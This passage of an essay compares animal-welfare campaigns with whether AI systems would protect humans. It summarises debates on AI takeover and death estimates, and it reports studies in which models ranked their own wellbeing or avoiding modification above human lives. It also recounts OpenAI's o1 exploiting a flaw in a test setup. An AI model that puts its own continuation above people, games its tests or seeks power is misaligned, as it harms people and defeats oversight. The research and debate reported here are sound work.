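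In rich countries, people are also switching from beef to poultry, which takes more animals to produce the same amount of meat. Germans ate a fifth less meat in 2022 than in 1980, yet the number of animals killed each year to feed the average German rose from ten to twenty, according to Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer?* (2026).

The campaign against battery cages is probably the movement's largest success. *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025), from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the campaign, estimates that the campaign has spared well over 300 million hens from cages in a decade. But the number of land animals slaughtered each year grew by about 1.6 billion in 2024 alone.

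### Money on each side

Groups working for farmed animals spend about $260 million a year, according to Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024*, which surveyed 211 of them. *Factory farming*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a higher figure, about $400 million and 3,000 people. The Animal Agriculture Alliance, an industry group, counts $1 billion, according to Pork Business' *Record $1-Billion Activist Funding Fuels Rising Physical Security Threats to U.S. Farmers*, but it may be including the whole budgets of groups that also work on pets and wildlife.

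JBS, the world's largest meat company, had revenue of about $77 billion in 2024, roughly 300 times the Stray Dog Institute's total. Estimates of worldwide meat sales generally exceed $1 trillion, about 4,000 times the Institute's total.

Most of that revenue pays for feed, animals and wages rather than campaigns. The pork industry let its opponents outspend it more than ten to one over Proposition 12. Revenue is a better guide to how much the industry would lose, and therefore how much it could afford to spend, if a measure threatened the whole business.

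Most of the money is also spent far from most of the animals. Groups based in North America and Europe account for 94 per cent of the spending, and they spend about 90 per cent of their money at home, while two-thirds of the world's laying hens are in Asia.

### Fur and dog meat

Advocates have abolished industries, but only small ones. Britain banned fur farming in 2000, when it had about a dozen fur farms left. The Netherlands and Norway followed, and in December 2025 Poland, then Europe's largest producer, adopted a ban that gives farmers eight years to close. By then demand had collapsed. Campaigners estimate that the number of animals killed on fur farms worldwide fell from about 140 million in 2014 to about 20 million in 2023.

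South Korea's parliament voted 208 to 0 in January 2024 to ban the breeding, slaughter and sale of dogs for meat from February 2027. Open Philanthropy's *Ten big wins in 2024 for farmed animals* (2024) lists the vote. The government counted about 1,150 farms with roughly half a million dogs, and offered the farmers compensation. In a 2022 poll, only 8 per cent of South Koreans said they had eaten dog in the past year, down from 27 per cent in 2015. The ban does not cover the chicken industry, which slaughters around a billion birds a year.

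Both examples support the idea that cost to the powerful limits what campaigns can achieve. Decades of campaigning may have helped to put people off fur and dog meat, so the examples do not show that campaigners only ended trades that were already declining for other reasons. Cost does not explain why the EU's cage ban has taken so long, since a cage-free egg costs only one or two cents more to produce, according to Works in Progress.

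### Olson's account of small groups

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a popular reform can fail even when its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a cage ban would cost 1,000 egg farmers $100,000 each, and would be worth $2 each to 100 million people who dislike cages. The public would gain $200 million and the farmers would lose $100 million. But if $50,000 of lobbying can stop the ban, a single farmer would save money by paying for all of it. No member of the public would spend more than $2 to defend the ban, and each would get it anyway if other people paid.

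More generally, if a group of *n* equal members would gain *V* in total from something that costs *C*, one member has reason to pay for it alone only if *V*/*n* is greater than *C*. This condition is harder to meet in larger groups. Members of small groups can also see who isn't contributing. Olson argued that large groups organise only if they can compel people to join or offer them something that outsiders don't get. One of his examples was the American Farm Bureau Federation, which attracted farmers with insurance and other business services. It later helped bring the Supreme Court case against Proposition 12.

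Animals are in a worse position than Olson's large groups because the hens that would gain most cannot contribute anything. Their human supporters gain only the satisfaction of seeing cages eliminated, which people who contributed nothing can also enjoy.

According to an opinion piece in The Grocer, the National Farmers' Union in Britain opposes a ban on enriched cages, while 94 per cent of the public opposes keeping hens in cages. We would expect this conflict from Olson's theory, but the government is still planning a ban.

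Olson acknowledged that his theory was less useful for charities, whose members may give for moral reasons even if their own contribution makes no noticeable difference. Such people have funded animal campaigns since 1824. The theory also fits poorly with the cases of fur farmers and dog farmers, who were small groups with everything at stake. South Korea's dog farmers organised and won time and money, but they lost their trade. A small group is easier to organise but has few votes. Pork producers are harder to beat because a few large companies can coordinate the lobbying and whole regions depend on the industry for jobs.

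### Exemptions for farming

Legislators have often exempted farms from animal protection laws. Cruelty to animals is a crime in most countries, but Open Philanthropy notes that the laws typically exempt farm animals. Rethink Priorities' *Do countries comply with EU animal welfare laws* points out that the US federal humane slaughter law excludes poultry. Birds make up well over 90% of the land animals Americans kill for food.

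Some American states allow any treatment of farm animals that is "commonly accepted". Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* found that most Americans reject standard practices, and recommends challenging such exemptions in court on that basis. But judges may well decide that the phrase means accepted among farmers, in which case a cruel practice becomes legal once enough farms adopt it. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down a rule that treated practices as humane if agricultural colleges taught them, but let farmers keep using gestation crates.

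Exemptions are the immediate reason that most American farm animals have so little protection. The most likely reason legislators granted those exemptions is the size of the industry.

### Secret filming and weak inspection

Several American states have tried to stop activists from filming on farms. Idaho passed such a law in 2014, after a group released a video of workers beating dairy cows. Courts have since struck down all or part of the laws in Idaho, Utah, Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina, mostly for violating freedom of speech. Factory farming is just as normal in states that never banned filming, so the bans can't be a main cause of it. They may even backfire, since Jesse Robbins and colleagues found in 2016 that people who learned about these laws trusted farmers less and were more likely to support stricter welfare rules.

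Weak inspection probably matters more. Officials inspected only 2.2 per cent of British farms in 2024, according to the Animal Law Foundation's *February Newsletter*. At that rate, the average farm would get a visit every 45 years. Inspectors found breaches on 28.4 per cent of the farms they visited, though the rate across all farms may be lower, since some inspections follow complaints. Only 2.2 per cent of confirmed breaches led to a prosecution. The inspection rate was 2.53 per cent in 2023, according to *Report demands animal law enforcement reform* (Webb, 2025).

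Some rules are easier to enforce than others. EU countries eventually complied with the ban on barren cages. But farmers still dock the tails of as many as 90 per cent of EU pigs, according to Rethink Priorities, although the EU has banned routine docking since 1994. An inspector can see whether a shed contains cages, but a farmer can argue that docking was necessary to stop the pigs from biting each other's tails.

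Better inspection would help animals that already have some legal protection, but not most farmed fish, which have no such protection for inspectors to enforce.

### Production moving abroad

If one country raises its welfare standards, farmers elsewhere can supply a cheaper product. Britain banned sow stalls in 1999, well before the rest of the EU, and its breeding herd shrank by roughly half over the next decade or so. Imports from countries that still used stalls filled part of the gap. But British pig farmers also faced swine fever, foot-and-mouth disease and a strong pound, so it isn't clear how much of the decline the ban caused.

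The threat differs by product. Compassion in World Farming reports that less than 2.5 per cent of the world's eggs cross a border, because fresh eggs don't keep for long. Dried egg and frozen pork travel much more easily. A ban on sales, like California's, avoids the problem because it covers imports too.

### Appealing species

People might simply protect the animals they like. In *What success looks like for animals*, Masterson cites the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis's observation that many people condemn eating dogs but very few condemn eating fish, even though dogs and fish are similar in many relevant ways. Being well liked must have helped the dogs in South Korea, as it helped whales and pandas.

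Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm-animal programme, argued in Current Affairs' *Why Factory Farming is a Moral Atrocity* (2024) that rabbits are a problem for this explanation. They are mammals, people find them cute, and many families keep one as a pet, yet 94 per cent of the EU's farmed rabbits, about 72 million animals, live in cages, according to Compassion in World Farming. Octopuses are much less cuddly, but Washington State and California banned octopus farming in 2024, before anyone had opened a commercial farm there.

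The octopus bans fit the cost explanation well, since there was no industry to object. The rabbit case fits less well, because Europe's rabbit industry is small and a cage ban would be cheap, yet the Commission has not set a date for one.

Advocates don't simply favour the animals the public likes most. Only about a third of the movement's spending targets particular kinds of animal. Chickens receive 26 per cent of what the Stray Dog Institute calls animal-specific spending, compared with 5 per cent for pigs and 2 per cent for cattle.

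### Voters and shoppers

Most people buy factory-farmed products, even though most say they dislike factory farming. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 British adults in which 96 per cent found it unacceptable to keep pigs for weeks in cages too small to turn around in. Yet around 90 per cent of people in Britain eat meat or fish, and the number of animals slaughtered there has risen by about a fifth in a decade.

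People who vote for a ban but buy the cheaper product aren't necessarily hypocrites. One shopper who pays extra for better eggs changes almost nothing, but a ban would bind everyone. Many shoppers also believe that the meat they buy comes from well-treated animals, and some can't afford to pay more. Works in Progress cites European surveys in which 72 per cent of the richest fifth, but only 42 per cent of the poorest, said they would pay extra for higher welfare.

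Supermarkets widen the price gap between cage-free and caged eggs. Open Philanthropy found that in 2025 cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents a dozen more than caged eggs. A Target store in Chicago charged $1.70 more for them. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for the same price as caged eggs in Chicago.

Campaigners have therefore pressed companies to change, since one supermarket's decision covers millions of shoppers. More than 2,700 companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, and over 1,400 had done so by mid-2025. But companies can break their promises, as Walmart and Kroger did, and states can postpone their laws, as Arizona did when its governor delayed a ban on eggs from caged hens by seven years.

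On 25 September 2022, Switzerland held a binding vote on a popular initiative to add a ban on all factory farming to the constitution. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to meet organic standards, which would also have applied to imports. Early polls showed a slim majority in favour, but 62.9 per cent voted no, and Basel-Stadt was the only canton to vote yes.

The Swiss had got rid of battery cages three decades earlier, and their law already limited a farm to 18,000 laying hens. Some people may therefore have voted against the initiative because they thought Swiss farms were good enough. Opponents also warned of higher prices and conflict with trade agreements. Still, the initiative included a long transition and protection from cheap imports, and Switzerland could afford it. Voters in Switzerland and California have accepted bans on particular cages, but the Swiss rejected this initiative,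 which would have made most meat and eggs more expensive.

### Harm through use and harm through displacement

People harm farmed animals by using them, and harm most wild animals by taking over their habitats. Whales are an exception, since whalers killed them for oil and meat. Advocates for the two groups have faced different obstacles.

Advocates for farmed pigs face a permanent opponent, because farmers earn money from the pigs and giving each one more space raises their costs. The industry has lobbyists, exemptions and closed barns. Wild animals are often harmed by people who have no stake in them. The dam builders in the snail darter case wanted the river and gained nothing from killing the fish. Advocates for wild animals must therefore find out that a species is in the way, prove it, and then fight a different opponent over each dam or housing estate.

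Governments can compromise by leaving wild animals the land people don't want, and they have mostly done so. No similar compromise exists for farmed hens, because people want their eggs.

A good substitute can end harm through use, as cheaper oils helped to do for whales. Meat substitutes haven't yet done this for farm animals, and Works in Progress puts their market share at no more than 2 per cent. Harm through displacement falls when people need less land. Better crop yields have halved farmland per person since the mid-20th century, but the population has grown, and land that farmers no longer need can still go to houses or roads.

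Success also has different effects on animal populations. When a fur farm closes, there are fewer mink because nobody breeds the next generation, whereas the animals in a forest that loggers leave alone can go on breeding there.

Leaving room for wild animals can conflict with reducing suffering on farms, because livestock takes up most of the world's farmland. Free-range hens need more land than caged ones. Beef needs far more land than chicken, but Works in Progress estimates that a kilogram of beef involves a day or two of suffering and a kilogram of chicken involves dozens of days. Choosing chicken over beef would therefore leave more room for wild animals but cause more suffering on farms.

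## Whether some AI systems would care about humans

The campaigns for carthorses, whales and hens all started with people who already cared about animals. A coalition of pro-human AI systems would likewise need members that already cared about humans, and researchers disagree about whether any would exist. Very little care might be enough, because a rich AI civilisation could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its wealth. In tests, current models show some regard for humans, but they also make choices that put AI systems ahead of people, and their answers depend a good deal on the task.

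### Christiano's case for slight kindness

In 2023 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI systems would not automatically share the broad concern for other beings that many humans have. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, agreed. But he objected to what he saw as Soares's stronger suggestion that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone just to use their atoms.

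Christiano measured an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He suggested treating a mind as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them were kind. A population of AI systems is more literally an economy, so the same measure applies when most systems are indifferent to humans but a few with modest wealth care about them.

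Christiano estimated that humans would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. This is plausible, since world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and groups working for farmed animals alone spend about twice a millionth of that, or $240 million. He thought that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky saw a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would not give even a trillionth, which would be $120 a year. He saw no basis for such confidence when humans, the one intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

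Kindness on this scale takes so few resources that neither evolution nor training selects strongly against it. Christiano therefore thinks that whether a mind has it depends mostly on accidents of how the mind formed, and that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Kindness arose in humans without anyone trying to produce it, whereas AI companies train their systems to imitate people and to do what people like.

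Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. He concluded that machine learning was very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if ten separate things push humans towards kindness, a few things will probably push other kinds of mind towards it too.

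Christiano took more seriously the counterargument that evolution shaped humans while they were not very smart, and might eventually have removed their kindness if it had continued as they grew smarter. Developers do keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano replied that this matters only if kindness is a handicap in training, but he agreed that enough training on tasks where it is a serious handicap would remove it.

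He still worried about AI systems seizing power. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people through war and rapid industrial growth, and was arguing against people who put the chance near 100 per cent.

### Help that humans would hate

Soares conceded that if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He called the willingness to spend this small share *pseudokindness*, because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. But he doubted that an AI system would satisfy those preferences in the right way.

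An AI system might grant every human's wishes, for example, but only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Babies are a harder case, since it isn't clear whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting it grow up. Soares also guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would be tempted to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. Even an AI system that wanted to help humans might similarly use the same resources to create a version of them that it liked better.

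In another essay that year, he applied this to the horses that people still keep for pleasure. He agreed that an AI system that enjoyed having humans around would spare them, but only if it liked them more than anything else it could make from the same materials. He thought that getting a system to care even a tiny bit about humans, and to keep caring as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI the right goals.

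Pet breeding supports Soares's worry, since people who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Christiano answered that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated it. He thought only some utilitarians would press on. Humans also have an advantage over pugs because humans can explain what they object to.

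Soares replied that the damage could come gradually. Creatures with inconsistent preferences might agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager might if given the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. This is more worrying than the wish-granting example, because asking the beneficiaries at every step would not prevent it. Still, the exchange changed his view slightly, and he came to see at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI system with alien goals would keep humans around and change them to suit itself.

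Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, doubted that such care would survive much thought. People once felt they had duties to gods and spirits, and they dropped those duties without feeling any less moral once they stopped believing in gods. An AI system might similarly decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused category, and that the humans who happened to be alive deserved no more consideration than all the beings it could create instead. Another participant answered that a system with any kindness would steer its own thinking away from conclusions it now found horrifying. This would help less if its views changed gradually than if they changed suddenly.

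### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disputes some optimists' argument that AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines superintelligent systems building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. To leave a hole that lets light reach Earth, they would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or less than half a billionth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that being rich is not enough to make Arnault give someone that amount.

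The comparison with Arnault shows that wealth does not make an indifferent system generous, but Christiano never claimed that it does. Arnault would happily spend $77 on something he wanted, and in 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. Yudkowsky himself wrote that almost everything depends on the words "if he wanted to". The comparison also shows how little a caring system would have to give up. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so by Yudkowsky's figures all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

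AI systems that were indifferent to humans might still leave them some sunlight if the systems were easygoing and already had enough. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely, because companies train AI systems to solve hard problems, which teaches persistence. For example, when OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into a piece of software, the software failed to start. The model found a mistake in how the test had been set up, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy print out the answer. A company whose system was content with very little would consider it a failure and build another.

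### A share or a price

People care about animals, but they spend far more on using them than on helping them. Critics of Christiano's argument take this as a warning that an AI system's slight concern for humans could be outweighed by a larger aim, just as someone who slightly likes flowers will still pave over them to build a car park.

The comparison with farming is probably too pessimistic, since an AI system would have no obvious reason to breed humans as people breed chickens. Wild animals are a closer comparison, and people have left them far more than a millionth of the land, though mainly where land was cheap.

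How much an AI system that cares "slightly" about humans would give them depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose a system divides resources *R* between its own projects, *x*, and humans, *h*. If it tries to maximise (1 − *k*) ln *x* + *k* ln *h*, it will give humans the share *k* however rich it becomes, so if *k* is a billionth, they will get a billionth of everything. If it instead maximises *x* + *wh*, where *w* is the value it puts on a unit spent on humans, it will give them nothing when *w* is less than 1. One critic compared this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than filling 1 per cent of the fruit bowl with apples.

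Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he meant the first kind of caring. He pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepted that a system concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans in it. Nobody knows which kind of caring would result from training.

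### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths in a takeover

In 2025 Greenblatt estimated what would happen if *misaligned* AI systems, whose goals badly conflict with what their developers intended, took effectively all power. He guessed that about half of the people now alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent.

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth after the takeover, which would kill humans as a side effect if nobody protected them. Building shelters and moving people into them would probably delay the growth by less than a month and reduce the resources the systems eventually control by less than a billionth. Greenblatt gave an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to protect humans, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give a 68 per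 cent chance that humans survive the growth. He raised this figure, partly because he saw a 30 per cent chance that the systems would care much more than slightly, and settled on a 15 per cent chance of extinction from this cause.

Killing during the takeover added about 5 percentage points, and an active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition added about 4. If humans avoided extinction, he expected about 35 per cent of them to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

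Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would be kind enough to want humans alive at about 50 per cent. The rest of his 85 per cent estimate comes from trade, including the possibility that AI systems would keep humans alive because aliens they met later might pay for them. Readers who find that possibility far-fetched would arrive at a lower figure.

Other critics thought Greenblatt was underestimating how violent an AI takeover would be. One argued that starting a nuclear war might be the quickest way for an AI system to seize power, especially if a rival might strike first. Greenblatt answered that human coups usually kill a small part of the population and that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. The comparison with coups is weak, though, because people who seize a country usually need its inhabitants afterwards.

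Another critic thought a slightly kind system would scan people's brains and store the data, because feeding their bodies would take more resources. Greenblatt counted this as death unless the people agreed to it or would have accepted it on reflection. He thought rounding people up would take most of the resources, and the system would have to do that either way.

Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. One of these assumptions is that a multipolar world is more dangerous for humans, because when many misaligned systems compete for power, at least one is more likely to gain from killing people on a large scale.

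Soares told Greenblatt that they agreed on the main point, since even in the better outcomes humans would end up like zoo animals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more comfortable outcome, in which AI systems that value human welfare even slightly leave people able to live well on modest resources, but permanently without power.

### How models rank human and AI interests

Christiano and Soares were arguing about systems that did not exist, but researchers have since begun to measure what existing models appear to value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first.

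They then assigned each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the probability of a model preferring *x* to *y* was as close as possible to

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a model's answers were random or contradictory, no set of values would fit them well. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a loop in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

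The team also worked out exchange rates by varying the quantities. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. More reassuringly, larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI system gained power by force.

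These exchange rates are not stable enough to be read as the weight a model gives to humans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put similar choices to five models, either as a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, and the models still preferred saving a life to receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within the categories of human life and self-preservation were among the least stable.

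Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the writing task. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings. Christiano's measure assumes that an agent has a fairly definite share to give, but for current models that share would depend on what they had been asked to write.

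Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, then asked them to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it would fund.

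Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. When told outright to try harder, the models produced the better piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could have put in more effort. When the prize was plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work done for no prize. This suggests that models respond to the strong aversions that developers train into them, and much less to the finer preferences that appear in forced choices. A weak preference for human survival would be of little use if it never affected the model's work.

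### Bias toward AI-written text

AI systems might also favour one another in everyday business. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. A small group of people were given the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item GPT-4 had described.

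| Items | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People liked the AI-written descriptions less than the models did, which suggests that the models weren't simply recognising better writing. But the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the gap disappeared for films described by the older GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues warn that a bias towards AI-written text could push people who don't use AI out of markets where AI systems do the buying.

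A second analysis makes the result look less like loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data, nearly 22,000 choices, to check whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and an advantage of five points would almost certainly have been detected. The models share a taste in prose, but a person who has a chatbot write the advertisement would benefit from it as much as an AI system would, so that taste is little evidence of whose interests the models care about.

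### Regard for third parties

Tests in which models act as agents more closely resemble the situation of humans without power. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put five leading models into seven settings where they worked with, managed or experimented on other AI systems. The models' behaviour was often consistent with concern for the other systems' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this behaviour the most, and was the most likely to support an AI assistant that expressed distress and to give the subjects of its experiments a way to leave.

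This is mild evidence for Christiano's view, since the models were considerate towards agents under their control. But those agents were AI systems, and concern for them could compete with concern for humans. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such concern might make misaligned systems more likely to cooperate.

Models protected animals much less when nobody had asked them to consider the animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) had ten models book activities for users. Nine of them chose options that avoided harm to animals significantly less often than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, choosing such options 64.7 per cent of the time, which was about the chance level. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 chose them 19 per cent of the time.

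The test was deliberately hard, because the harmful activity was always the closest match to the user's request. A model that tried to be helpful without considering animals would score below chance. But humans without power could be in the same position as the bull. If AI systems mostly work for other AI systems, their clients will often not mention human welfare. Models might treat humans better than bulls, because developers put much more effort into training concern for humans, but this test can't be used to check that.

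### What behaviour in tests can show

Together, these studies are good evidence that today's training can produce AI systems with at least some regard for those weaker than themselves. They don't show how long that regard would last.

Training rewards a system for appearing to care about people. A system that does care and one that has only learnt to appear to could give identical answers in every test so far. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the two to behave differently once a system is powerful enough to ignore its developers, and no test has put a model in that position. Yudkowsky also argues that a friend's apparent lack of ambition to rule the universe proves little, because nobody has ever offered the friend the universe. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that puts human lives above money has not shown what it would do if it could gain a galaxy by choosing otherwise.

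Results from one model may not apply to the next, either. Companies replace their models every few months, often with ones trained longer on tasks where success is easy to score. If Christiano is right that kindness disappears only when it gets in the way of training, researchers should measure models' regard for humans at several points in training to see whether it falls as they spend more time on such tasks.

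Whether an AI system would care about humans also depends on how its training fails. A system that ends up with a distorted version of what its developers wanted will probably have some concern for humans, but there is no particular reason to expect any from a system that only pretended to share their aims while pursuing unrelated ones. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano is about which failure is more likely.

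### Training concern for humans into AI

Humans have some control over what AI systems value, whereas hens never had a say in what kind of people would run farms. Developers already use this control to train models to be considerate and to refuse harmful requests.

Training can change a model's preferences as well as its answers to familiar questions. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including in situations it wasn't trained on. The same method might also change how much weight a model gives to human lives.

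This advantage has limits. The companies that train systems to care about humans also train them for persistence, obedience and profit, and do not always know which of these a system will follow when they conflict. Training can also instill values that the developer did not intend, as presumably happened when OpenAI's GPT-4o came to value a Japanese life ten times as highly as an American one. And humans will keep this control only while they do the training.

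### Care that comes in blocks

People who cared about animals came from all parts of society. The snail darter's defenders included a zoologist, a law student and his professor, and even the unsympathetic Parliament that Richard Martin faced had a few dozen members willing to vote to protect cattle. If one person in a hundred cares about something, a country of millions will have tens of thousands of people who do, spread across its courts, newspapers and political parties.

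AI systems' values may not vary like this, because every copy of a model starts with the same values. Suppose a million AI systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of caring about humans. About 100,000 of them would care, and the chance that none did would be practically zero. Now suppose the million systems were copies of ten models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance. On average, 10 per cent of the systems would still care, but the chance that none did would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

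Different companies' models are not fully independent either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across companies, and suspected that this was because they learn from much of the same text. If ten models were similar enough to count as only three independent chances, the probability that none cared would rise to 73 per cent. Similarity could also help humans, since whatever made one model care would probably affect the others. It makes it more likely that nearly all AI systems care about humans or that nearly none do, and less likely that those who care are a small, scattered minority like the animal advocates.

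Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's answers change considerably with the task, so copies of one model won't always act alike. A copy that writes news might treat humans differently from one that manages a warehouse. But copies would vary less than humans do, because the warehouse copies would still mostly agree with each other.

A bloc of AI systems that cared about humans would have some advantages over a scattered minority. Its members would want the same things, so they would find it easier than human campaigners do to agree on a plan and get everyone to contribute. But the bloc would also be easier to eliminate, because a company could replace every copy of a caring model with a more profitable one within weeks. Britain's opponents of animal protection had no way to replace Richard Martin and all his supporters at once.

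## Whether a caring minority could afford to protect humans

If only a small minority of AI systems cared about humans, that minority would need some way to stop the other systems from harming humans, and the most peaceful way is to pay them not to. A minority with a tenth of the world's resources could probably afford this if humans used a tiny part of the total, but not if the other systems wanted much of what humans use. Even an affordable arrangement could fail later, because competition might shrink the minority, or because its willingness to pay might tempt other systems to threaten humans in order to be paid.

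### Trading for protection

Animal advocates sometimes buy protection directly. In 1987 the American group Defenders of Wildlife began compensating ranchers for livestock killed by wolves, which gave the ranchers less reason to fight the wolves' return, whether or not they cared about wolves.

The philosopher Toby Ord described such bargains in his 2015 article "Moral Trade". A *moral trade* is a voluntary exchange in which at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to a world with advanced AI in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research institute Forethought. They suppose that most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and that improving it would be cheap. The few who care could then pay the rest to treat digital minds better. If AI systems held most of the power, humans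 could be in the digital minds' position.

AI systems that care about humans could offer indifferent systems energy, computing power or support on an unrelated matter in return for leaving humans alone. For example, if the indifferent systems were evenly split over who should get Mars, a pro-human bloc with a tenth of the votes could decide the vote for whichever side promised to leave humans alone. But allies can also trade away a weak party's interests, as many Democrats did in 2026 when they accepted weaker wildlife law to get clean energy built faster.

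MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent systems to be good at trading. The systems could write contracts that nobody can break and put a great deal of effort into finding deals that suit everyone. The gains from trade are smaller when every side always wants more of the same resources. A system that wants as many data centres as possible won't sell the Earth for fewer data centres than it could build there. This is a serious obstacle to making nearly the whole future go well through trade, which is the possibility MacAskill and Moorhouse examine. Protecting humans would require buying much less, so a minority might be able to pay full price for the one planet it needs.

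A harder problem is that every dangerous AI system has to agree to spare humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who tries to buy every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait and gets most of them, although some owners refuse to sell. He still has a fine collection, but if nine out of ten dangerous AI systems accept payment to spare humans, the tenth can still kill them. The caring minority would therefore have to pay some systems to restrain others. It would also need secure property of its own, because other systems could otherwise take its resources instead of trading for them.

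Many AI systems that each care a little about humans might be able to protect them without a devoted minority. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 100 AI systems each value human survival at two units of energy, and protecting humans takes 100 units. None would provide all 100 alone, but if each contributed one unit, each would get something it valued at two. This is Mancur Olson's problem of large groups, and contracts binding every system to contribute would solve it.

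### What a tenth of the world's resources could buy

Suppose, for illustration, that pro-human AI systems hold 10 per cent of all resources and spend 1 per cent of their share on humans. Their budget for humans is then 0.1 per cent of all resources. That is ten times what they need if protecting humans takes 0.01 per cent of all resources, but only a tenth of what they need if it takes 1 per cent.

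Suppose their share of all resources shrinks by 2 per cent a year. After 80 years they hold about 2 per cent, because 0.98⁸⁰ is roughly 0.2, and their budget for protecting humans is about 0.02 per cent of all resources. That is still enough if protection takes 0.01 per cent, but it won't be for much longer. The table shows how long the budget would be enough if protection took different shares of all resources, including Yudkowsky's figure of half a billionth for leaving Earth its sunlight.

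| Price of protection, as a share of all resources | Share shrinks 2% a year | Share shrinks 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never affordable | Never affordable |
| 0.01% | 114 years | 22 years |
| Half a billionth | About 720 years | About 140 years |

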